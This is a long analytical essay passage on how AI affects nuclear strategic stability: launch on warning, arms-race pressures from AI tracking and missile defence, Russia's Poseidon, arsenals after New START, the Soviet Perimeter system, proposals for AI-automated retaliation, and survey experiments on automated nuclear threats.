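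Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and Horowitz argues that they also account for decisions made under stress and at short notice. Rapid defeat is still dangerous. If a plan calls for nuclear use when the army is collapsing, and AI shortens that collapse from three weeks to three days, leaders will face the decision sooner and with less time for diplomacy.

Faster attacks do not always defeat an enemy sooner. AI Frontiers reports that American forces used AI to help strike more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, yet the fighting continued for months. One analysis called it a "90-second war" because each cycle of finding and attacking a target was so short. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war provides little evidence about how a nuclear-armed government would have reacted.

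Launch on warning protects missiles from an attack already on its way, so even a very rapid conventional defeat is not in itself a reason to adopt it. A country with safe submarines could lose its army in two days and still decide on the third whether to use nuclear weapons. The case for launch on warning is much stronger if conventional attacks also threaten nuclear forces or the command system. The country could then be losing its ability to retaliate with every hour of fighting, and fear of a disarming attack could lead it to fire early. Crisis instability refers to this pressure to fire early, not to nuclear use meant only to stop an invasion.

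Language-model simulations described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggest that the wish to avoid defeat may be the more common motive for nuclear use. Leo Keay ran hundreds of simulated conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and found that nuclear use tended to begin when a side was about to lose in one region, well before its survival was at stake, and usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but the simulations drew on lessons from such exercises, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm each other.

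A country that adopts launch on warning out of fear has to rely on its alarms when it has least time to check them. Suppose its launch detectors have the same error rates as the systems in the table, and its leaders already put the chance of attack at 1 in 20. An alarm from the cruder system would be false about one time in six. An alarm from the better system would be false about one time in fifty, if the system worked as well in a crisis as in peacetime.

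## How AI affects the pressure to build up nuclear forces

A state that fears a disarming attack can respond quickly by adopting launch on warning, or more slowly by building more missiles, hiding them better or inventing new ways to deliver warheads. When a rival's software causes the fear, writers often call the slower response an AI arms race, but they also use that phrase for two other things.

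Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable AI systems. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to explain how this competition differs from the nuclear competition of the Cold War. Private companies lead it, the product is digital, and the technology may advance before diplomats finish negotiating.

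Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, argue that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces. In May 2025 India struck a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles, which used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But the short distance and the missile's speed would create that incentive even without AI guidance.

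Acton's definition of arms-race instability requires a state to build up its nuclear force for fear of an opponent's first strike. An advantage in commercial AI does not meet that definition by itself, and neither does automated nuclear planning, but either can lead to arms-race instability. If state A's AI companies pull far ahead, state B may start building launchers before A's armed forces have used the new models for anything. If A automates its nuclear planning, B may expand its own force because it concludes that A is preparing to fight a nuclear war.

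### Doubt as a reason to build

B may feel pressure to build more launchers even without proof that A can find its missiles. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. They argued that AI might be destabilizing because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". B's planners can see A's satellites, but they can't tell how often A's software is right. Most would rather waste money by overrating the software than risk losing their deterrent by underrating it. In the worked model, one such overestimate led B to want four times as many launchers as it needed.

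A would find it hard to reassure B, because showing B where the software fails would also show B how to hide. A may even welcome B's doubt, since Geist and Lohn think it could win concessions in a crisis without A making a threat. The fear can also spread to countries A did not have in mind. Geist and Lohn note that the United States wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, while Russia and China worry that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own.

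These worries have some basis in history. In the late 1980s an American project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use AI to target Soviet mobile missiles. Its software would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to carry out.

How state A interprets state B's response depends on what B builds. Tunnels and camouflage netting threaten nobody. Decoy trucks are also harmless, but A may count them as real launchers. Extra warheads could destroy A's cities in retaliation or A's silos in a first strike, and A cannot tell from satellite images which B intends. If A responds with more warheads or better tracking, B will have spent money without becoming safer.

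Some workshop participants thought B might not need to build more launchers at all. They included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, which pit two programs against each other to produce convincing fakes. They thought most machine learning is inherently easy to fool, so states could use such methods to hide their launchers. If B trusted its ability to mislead A's software, it would have less reason to expand its arsenal. But B could not test its tricks against a secret system, so if it were cautious it would probably want some extra launchers as well.

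### Missile defences that improve without growing

AI could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys. Suppose that A, the state with the tracking system in the worked model, also has 100 interceptors that can each stop one object, and B sends nine decoys with every warhead. If A cannot tell them apart, only about one interceptor in ten hits a warhead, so A stops about 10. If AI identifies every warhead, A can stop 100.

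This improvement matters most after a first strike. If B launches all 300 of its warheads, 200 still get through. If A has destroyed all but 60, the better software cuts the number that get through from 50 to none. To land 50 warheads again, B would need 150 to survive A's attack, which would take 750 launchers instead of 300. B would have to work this out without any visible sign of change, because A would still have 100 interceptors.

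Kent and Thaler thought modest missile defences might be safe but nationwide ones generally would not be. They judged that even the first phase of the system the United States was planning in 1990 seemed to exceed the safe level. Better software could push a defence past that level without new interceptors, and a state that sees its rival would gain from striking first has a motive to build up its own nuclear forces.

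American missile defence plans have become more ambitious again. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. Russia and China jointly condemned it that May as deeply destabilizing. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the eventual size of China's force will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

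Other states are already developing weapons that could get past defences. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Russia tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres, though it is probably several years from deployment. North Korea is testing manoeuvrable missiles meant to evade defences. Pakistan is working on a missile with several warheads, partly in response to Indian defences that use AI, according to Su and colleagues.

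Putting several warheads on a missile is an effective way to overwhelm a defence, but it can also make a crisis more dangerous. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, which pressures the other side to launch first. A country that adds warheads only to keep its retaliation credible can therefore appear to be preparing a first strike.

### Poseidon

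Russia's underwater drone Poseidon, first known as Status-6, is the clearest example of a new kind of nuclear weapon that depends on autonomy. Russian television revealed it in November 2015 by showing a briefing slide, a leak that most Western observers thought was deliberate. It looks like an enormous torpedo and runs on a small nuclear reactor. A submarine would release it in the Arctic. Because communicating with it underwater is difficult, it would find its own way past American defences to the coast. In October 2025 President Putin announced that Russia had tested it under reactor power.

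Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived its Poseidon nuclear torpedo as a last resort for retaliation, because it worried about American counterforce weapons and missile defences. The torpedo would strengthen deterrence stability, since interceptors built to hit missiles in space could not stop it. It would also be too slow for a disarming attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take about four days to cover 10,000 kilometres, and American missiles would still be in their silos when it arrived. In Schelling's terms it is a "good" weapon, which could devastate cities but gives nobody much reason to strike quickly. The submarines that carry it would still have to survive a first strike.

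The drone's effect on arms-race stability is worse. Russia is adding a new class of weapon because it fears losing its ability to retaliate, which is arms-race instability by definition, and New START did not limit the drone because it covered only missiles and bombers. Western observers saw the drone as a doomsday weapon rather than a safeguard. If the United States responded with more seabed sensors and drones to hunt it, these might also find Russia's missile submarines, giving Moscow another reason to build. The drone could also be used unintentionally, because leaders who agreed to a ceasefire on the second day might be unable to call it back.

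Progress in autonomy gave Russia a new way to respond to a threat it already feared. American AI did not cause Russia to build Poseidon, so AI's role here differs from its role in tracking.

### Current arsenals and the end of New START

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The overall total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

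| State | Warheads in stockpile, January 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era weapons |
| United States | about 3,700 | Stable in number, replacing nearly every system |
| China | about 620 | Growing, from about 600 a year earlier |
| France | about 290 | Stable, with an increase planned |
| Britain | about 225 | Likely to grow; the ceiling is now 260 |
| India | about 190 | Growing slowly |
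| Pakistan | about 170 | Stable, but likely to grow |
| Israel | about 90 | Probably stable |
| North Korea | about 60 | Growing |

The American figure comes from subtracting Russia's warheads from the two countries' joint share of 83 percent. Britain no longer publishes its number, so the table gives its pre-2021 ceiling. Estimates for China vary slightly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts its arsenal at about 600 warheads in July.

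No treaty has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces since New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By the time that period ended in August, the two governments were not talking, according to Kommersant's source.

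Either side could expand quickly by returning stored warheads to missiles that have room for them. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington had confirmed it was ready to do this and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons, Russian state media reported (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). He acknowledged that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

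Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian totals at more than 5,000 warheads each, including retired ones.

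Official data on American and Russian deployments ended with New START. Planners who know less about a rival's forces have more reason to assume the worst, and uncertainty about the rival's software gives them another.

### How much of the build-up is about survivability, and how much about AI

Kristensen and Korda attribute nuclear modernization to ageing weapons, the wish for new capabilities, lobbying, media hype and the lack of treaties. They think the most important reason may be the desire for a secure second strike as rivals improve their offences and defences. Ageing explains much of the American programme, which is replacing missiles, submarines and bombers without much change in the number of warheads. The desire for survivable forces probably explains more of China's programme.

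China had about 290 warheads in 2019. Since 2020 it has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China expanded mainly because it feared American counterforce weapons and missile defences. China had designed its earlier force to deter the Soviet Union, and stopped building in the 1980s once it could strike back at Soviet cities. That force could barely reach the United States, which Beijing came to see as its main adversary after 2011.

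Others see China's nuclear buildup as an attempt to match the United States, coerce China's neighbours or prepare for a limited nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described experts as divided over whether military threats or a revisionist agenda explains the buildup.

The silos fit Zhang's account fairly well. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would need 640, or 41 percent of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy. China also keeps most of its warheads in storage and does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in these silos, although it has the technology. A country planning a disarming attack would probably load multiple warheads on each missile and keep fewer in storage. But China has also been adding launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. These would help China in a regional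 war but do little to secure retaliation against the United States, so survivability probably does not explain the whole build-up.

The evidence that AI caused any of this is much weaker. Su and colleagues write that emerging technologies such as AI are driving nuclear modernization "in large part", but they cite only the 2025 edition of Kristensen and Korda's survey for this. The 2026 edition does not mention AI in its list of motives, and it assumes that AI in nuclear command mainly does supporting work such as predicting maintenance needs.

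The timing also makes AI less likely to be the original cause of China's buildup. Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16, when AI tracking was still mostly a prospect. Silos do not rely on concealment, so a government might well build them if it feared AI would find its mobile launchers. But China has also fielded new road-mobile missiles, so it still relies partly on concealment.

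There is better evidence that experts worry about AI than that it has caused a build-up. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for tracking mobile launchers would, once mature, threaten their ability to retaliate. Geist and Lohn thought similar fears had helped turn Russia back to a large silo-based missile, Sarmat, after it had planned to rely on mobile ones. The closest thing to a direct link between AI and a build-up is a proposal rather than a decision to build. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, proposed mobile land-based missiles for the United States because AI and better sensors might reveal where its submarines are.

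There is no public record of a government ordering a warhead or launcher because of a rival's AI, so the link between AI and the present build-up is only an inference. AI could matter more from now on. China could stop expanding its arsenal in the 1980s because it knew roughly what it needed to threaten Soviet cities. If American tracking keeps improving in ways that Beijing cannot measure, Chinese planners will find it harder to decide that they have enough weapons.

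### Counting weapons with tools that can also find targets

Better intelligence can also make a build-up unnecessary. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a few. But they also showed how few targets an American first strike would have to destroy, and Acton thinks fear of such a strike contributed to the Soviet build-up that followed.

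AI could do this kind of checking much more often and over a much wider area. Satellite images have become more important without New START data, and software could search them for new silos, launchers or submarine bases. Participants in the RAND workshops suggested using AI to verify treaties, and one group proposed that a future system might monitor compliance and rule on violations without human input. That seems unwise because a false report of hidden launchers could start the build-up that the treaty was meant to prevent.

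Geist and Lohn describe how better intelligence might lead to smaller arsenals. If rivals had less chance of preparing an attack in secret, the United States could reassure its allies with fewer weapons, and its adversaries would then have less to fear. They doubt this would happen easily. All sides would need similar access to the intelligence, peaceful intentions, and well-founded confidence in the system. A country with worse satellites and software would probably feel more exposed and trust its rival less.

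Software that counts missile launchers for arms-control inspectors can also help an attacker find them. Week-old photographs are enough for counting, but an attacker needs to know where the launchers are now. The 1991 START treaty relied on this difference. It let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open at their bases, where satellites could count them without revealing where they would hide in a crisis. AI weakens this protection because software can use an archive of old photographs to identify where launchers tend to go. Sharing only counts, or releasing images late, would reduce this risk but would not stop a state from analyzing images from its own satellites.

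Limiting the software itself would be very difficult. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they could measure neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25. No comparable test can show what military software will do.

A treaty could instead limit the weapons that would use the tracking data. In RAND's modelling, an attacker needed several warheads for each mobile launcher if its missiles took ten minutes to arrive, but only one or two if it fired accurate cruise missiles from close by. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers. AI could help check satellite images for violations, and neither side would have to reveal its software or the location of its mobile missiles.

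## Automated retaliation judged by all three kinds of stability

Keeping an attacker's missiles far from their targets gives the defender's leaders more time to order retaliation. A government that cannot count on that time could instead build a system to send the order without its leaders. The Soviet Union built at least part of such a system, and in 2019 two American writers suggested that the United States might need one based on AI. An enemy that knew of the system would gain less from killing the leaders, but the system might launch when nobody had attacked.

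### Perimeter

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them or cut them off before they could respond, as David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009). NATO was then preparing to base Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Soviet response was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

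1. In a crisis, the general staff in Moscow sends a message to a radio station in a bunker. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the nuclear missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
2. Instruments at the station monitor its link to the general staff and watch for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and the instruments detect explosions, the equipment assembles a launch order and transmits it to special command rockets up to 600 miles away.
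4. The command rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. Nuclear missiles that receive the order launch without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable. According to Blair, one was a command rocket that relayed an order to the other, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

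Accounts differ on whether a person had to approve the launch. Blair says a small team in the bunker carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the team a larger role. In a passage reprinted by Gizmodo, Thompson writes that the system shut down if the line to the general staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. An officer with that authority could refuse to launch, and so would be a much stronger safeguard than a crew trained only to follow a procedure.

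Former Soviet officials contradict one another more directly in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which collected interviews with them for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, so nobody needed to push a button. Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed this trigger, but that the head of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized".

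Both men may have been partly right, because the command rockets and the automatic trigger were separate devices. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, who said leaders could either launch the command rockets themselves or unblock a mechanism that let sensors launch them. The 1984 test showed that the rockets could pass on an order, but not what the sensors would do in a nuclear attack. Hoffman also says Soviet planners considered full automation and dropped it as too risky. People in the bunker most likely kept some part in the decision, though Kataev and Korobushin both described an automatic trigger. Their accounts are not fully independent, since Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview.

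Accounts agree more that leaders had to switch the system on. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that it was not on and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the system still existed but was not on hair-trigger alert.

The United States dealt with the same fear by relying on people. Blair reports that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were nearly the same as Perimeter's, but an officer judged whether they had been met.

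### An American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, compared with about 15 for a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch.

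Lowther and McGiffin point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the software would choose the response. The timing matters more for stability. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so a faulty radar alone could not have triggered it. The American system would act on its assessment of "the inbound threat", which makes it closer to automated launch on warning. A convincing false alarm might therefore be enough to start a war.

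Lowther and McGiffin treat AI as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, or put its missiles close to its rivals so that they face the same time pressure. Striking first on intelligence would make crisis instability official policy, and moving missiles closer would give both sides less time. Automation looks more reasonable compared with those two options than with forces that can survive an attack. Lowther and McGiffin say their main concern is not which option the country chooses.

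### Making sure the order arrives

In the worked model, B's order to retaliate always got through. Suppose instead that A destroys 80 percent of B's 300 launchers and also attacks B's leaders and communications, leaving a 50 percent chance that the order reaches the 60 surviving launchers. They destroy 45 percent of A if the order arrives and do nothing otherwise. A's expected damage from striking first is therefore 23 percent, and its strike threshold is 24 percent.

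If an automated system raises the chance of the order getting through to 95 percent, expected damage rises to 43 percent and the threshold to 45 percent. A would then have to be nearly twice as sure of an attack before striking first made sense. B could get similar results by building more launchers or hiding them better:

| B's choice | Launchers that survive | Chance the order gets through | Expected damage to A | A's strike threshold |
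|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 50% | 23% | 24% |
| Automate the order | 60 | 95% | 43% | 45% |
| Build up to 980 launchers | 196 | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Hide its 300 launchers better | 240 | 50% | 46% | 48% |

On these numbers, automation improves all three kinds of stability. Retaliation is more certain, A has less reason to strike first, and B doesn't need 680 extra launchers. Building those launchers instead would raise A's threshold slightly less than automation would, because 980 launchers would also do more damage if B struck first. With the old communications still in place, A would also keep an even chance of escaping retaliation altogether. That chance, which the averages don't show, might tempt a reckless leader.

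B's own leaders might also feel less pressure to fire early. A leader who expects retaliation even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is real. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that this was Perimeter's real purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov saying the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

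Surikov's interview lends this some support. He told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, mainly because well-informed officials did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. A dependable launch order would have removed part of that reason. Korobushin described a different posture, in which Soviet forces would launch while American missiles were still in the air. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. In both accounts, Soviet leaders were not content to wait. Perimeter may have been meant to change that, but the claim comes from people who admired the system, and no Soviet leader is known to have held back because of it.

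### Launching by mistake

The model also assumed that A suffers no damage if it waits and B decides not to attack. An automated system adds a chance, f, that B's missiles launch anyway because of a false trigger. If all 300 launch, A suffers the same damage as in a deliberate attack. If A's threshold without false triggers is T, its new threshold is:

(T − f) / (1 − f)

With T at 45 percent, a 1 percent chance of a false trigger during a crisis leaves the threshold at about 45 percent, and a 10 percent chance lowers it to 39 percent. The chance would have to reach 28 percent to return the threshold to 24 percent, its level before B automated. Fear of a false launch therefore gives A little added reason to strike first unless the system is extremely unreliable.

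That is little comfort, because a false launch would be a catastrophe even if A never considered attacking. A 1 percent chance of a false launch is worth accepting only if automation cuts the chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 percentage point. If the chance of attack is only half a percent without automation, no gain in deterrence could make up for the added risk. Automation therefore makes most sense for a state that has good reason to expect an attack.

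The risk of a false trigger also grows the longer the system is on. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each day, it is about 1 percent over a ten-day crisis and 31 percent over a year. Keeping Perimeter off in peacetime would have avoided most of this risk.

But the daily risk would probably rise in a crisis. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, notes that sensors and communications are likely to come under attack in a conventional war, and that an adversary has good reason to feed them false data beforehand. AI's success at Go, which Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned, came in a game where players can always see where the pieces are. A system like Perimeter faces a similar danger. If conventional bombing had cut the line to the general staff, a single nuclear explosion, perhaps meant as a warning, could have met both conditions for launch while the country's leaders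 were still alive.

### A threat nobody can take back

An enemy might doubt that a country would retaliate, either because its leaders could be dead or because surviving leaders might decide that retaliation was pointless. Automation could remove either doubt. It could also make other threats more believable, including threats to use nuclear weapons first.

Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) applied this idea to nuclear threats in *Out of the Loop*. A leader may be reluctant to give an order that would ruin his own country, but a computer takes that ruin into account only if someone programs it to.

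They tested the idea with an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded NATO member Estonia. All participants first read that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In two further versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. In one, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that this system was on.

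The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public, each of whom read the vague warning and one of the nuclear threats. With a clear nuclear threat of either kind, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent.

People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of the automated-system group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. The automated-system group also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, without NATO crossing the line, more than 13 points higher.

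The first study may have exaggerated the difference by explicitly telling participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left this out. Automation still made nuclear use seem more likely, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz had 117 members of Parliament read all three versions and answer the same questions about credibility, accidents and crossing the line. On average, the MPs estimated the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent if Putin kept control and 39.1 percent if the system was automated. They estimated the risk of accidental use at 26.3 percent with Putin in control and 28.2 percent with automation. Neither difference between the two nuclear threats was significant.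 But the automated threat made the MPs slightly less willing to cross the line, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

Oddly, automation deterred MPs without making nuclear use seem more likely to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

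### Which kind of stability the surveys measured

The survey questions correspond only loosely to the three kinds of stability:

| Question | Closest kind of stability | Effect of automation on the public, first study | Effect of automation on MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear use if NATO crosses the line? | Deterrence stability | Up 12.3 points | Not significant |
| Should Britain help cross the line? | None; it measures coercion | More opposition | Slightly more opposition |
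| How likely is nuclear use by mistake? | None; it measures the fear of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Not significant |
| Should Britain spend more on its armed forces, or give up its nuclear weapons? | Arms-race stability | Not significant | Not asked |

None of the questions measured crisis stability, because nobody had to say whether NATO should strike Russia first. People who feared an accidental launch might have wanted to destroy the Russian system before it could fire, or to keep their aircraft well away from it. The survey could not distinguish between these reactions.

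Compared with the vague warning, the nuclear threats made the public more willing to support a significant rise in military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not increase either effect, perhaps because opinion had already moved about as far as it would. A state that went from vague warnings to an automated threat might therefore still provoke a build-up. But support for military spending is weak evidence of this, since the money could go to tanks rather than nuclear weapons.

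The match with deterrence stability is weaker than it looks, because deterrence stability depends on retaliation after a first strike, and in the survey Russia would be the first to use nuclear weapons. Russia has started a war and threatens to respond to conventional missiles or aircraft with a nuclear launch. If the threat works, Russia keeps what it has conquered. If a NATO pilot strays across the line, a computer fires the first nuclear weapon. A more believable threat of this kind could make the relationship between Russia and NATO much less stable. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not a reason to adopt automated launch, which could raise the risk of nuclear use.

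The survey also told participants that the system was on. A real government would have to rely on its rival's word or on intelligence that might be wrong, and doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat considerably.

### Reasons to keep people in charge

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that leaders generally want to stay free to decide whether to escalate. This is a strong objection to an automated threat like the one in the survey, which works only because the leader gives up the chance to reconsider. It is a weaker objection to Perimeter, which Soviet leaders would have switched on only in a crisis and which took over only if they could no longer be reached. Lowther and McGiffin's system would fall in between, since the president would choose the responses in advance but might have no say in whether they were carried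 out. That system would also be hard to reconcile with Washington's promise to keep a human in the loop.

Leaders give up some control when they are frightened enough, as the American practice of delegating launch authority shows. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect that the states least confident in their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. They add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that it needed only a few trusted people to control them. Horowitz later named North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might find automation tempting.

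Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of an automated system. In the model, A's threshold depends on how likely A thinks B's order to retaliate is to get through. If B automates in secret, A still puts that chance at only 50 percent, and its threshold stays at 24 percent. B runs the risk of a false launch without deterring A any better, although B's leaders may still feel able to wait.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson explaining that Soviet officials were secretive by habit, feared that the United States might disable the system, and had built it partly to restrain themselves. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Lowther and McGiffin, by contrast,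 write that Washington learned of Perimeter and used US nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. Woolsey's reply suggests that Perimeter was not a well-understood part of deterrence, though he may have been discreet.

A country with survivable forces may not need automation. In the model, hiding B's launchers better raised A's threshold slightly more than automating the order did, without any risk of a false trigger. O'Brien makes a similar case for the United States, which always has missile submarines at sea. These submarines could carry sealed orders, as British ones do. Mobile command posts would help leaders stay in contact, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight would give them more time to decide.

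O'Brien also doubts that warning time is shrinking as quickly as Lowther and McGiffin think. Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is harder to track than a ballistic missile but slower over long distances, so it would give leaders more warning. Submarines could already launch cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien does not offer a reliable way to detect such missiles, but his remedies do not require one.

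Lowther and McGiffin accept that forces able to survive a first strike could deter one. They object that relying on such forces would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, and that moving missiles from silos to roads and railways would radically change a modernization plan already costing $494 billion over ten years. But an automated launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. It would launch the American silo missiles before they were destroyed, which matters much less to a country with submarines at sea. A small nuclear power with a few launchers and a vulnerable capital has a stronger case for automation, but it probably also has fewer satellites and radars to check whether an attack is real.

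## Which expert disagreements come from different meanings of stability

An automated launch system can make retaliation more certain and an accidental launch more likely. Two experts who agree on every fact could therefore still disagree about whether it is stabilizing. A shared vocabulary would settle most disputes about AI and nuclear weapons if they were like this one.

### Definitions in recent assessments

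Recent assessments define stability differently, though most draw on the same source. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz starts from first-strike stability, in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first. He then adopts a wider definition, in which countries see the balance of power between them as stable and have no need to start or escalate a war "unless it is deliberate". Under this definition, a planned invasion is compatible with stability, but a border war that began with a malfunctioning drone is not. Neither definition mentions arms racing.

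Zatsepina (*Waltzing into uncertainty*, 2026) and Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or build up nuclear forces. Both cite the chapter in which Acton lists Warner's definitions, as does Horowitz. Sethi prefers "deterrence stability", which depends on retaliation doing at least comparable damage, so that an attacker gains nothing.

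| Work | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Strategic stability | Pressure to strike first, and wars that nobody deliberately chose |
| Zatsepina | Strategic stability | Incentives for nuclear first use and nuclear arms racing |
| Su and colleagues | Strategic stability | Incentives for nuclear first use and nuclear build-ups |
| Sethi | Deterrence stability | Survivable forces, reliable command, time to decide, and beliefs about a rival's strength |

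Sethi's list includes risks to deterrence, crisis and arms-race stability. Exposed missiles weaken deterrence stability, and short decision times weaken crisis stability. Tampering with a command system could block retaliation or cause an accidental launch. A state that overestimates a rival's AI could strike early or rush to build countermeasures.

Even authors who share a definition do not always keep to it. Zatsepina's definition covers *nuclear* arms racing, but much of the evidence for a new arms race concerns competition in AI. One example is the national AI strategy that Putin approved in February 2024, which is 40 pages longer than the 2019 version. A reader who remembered the definition might think Zatsepina's conclusion is about warheads.

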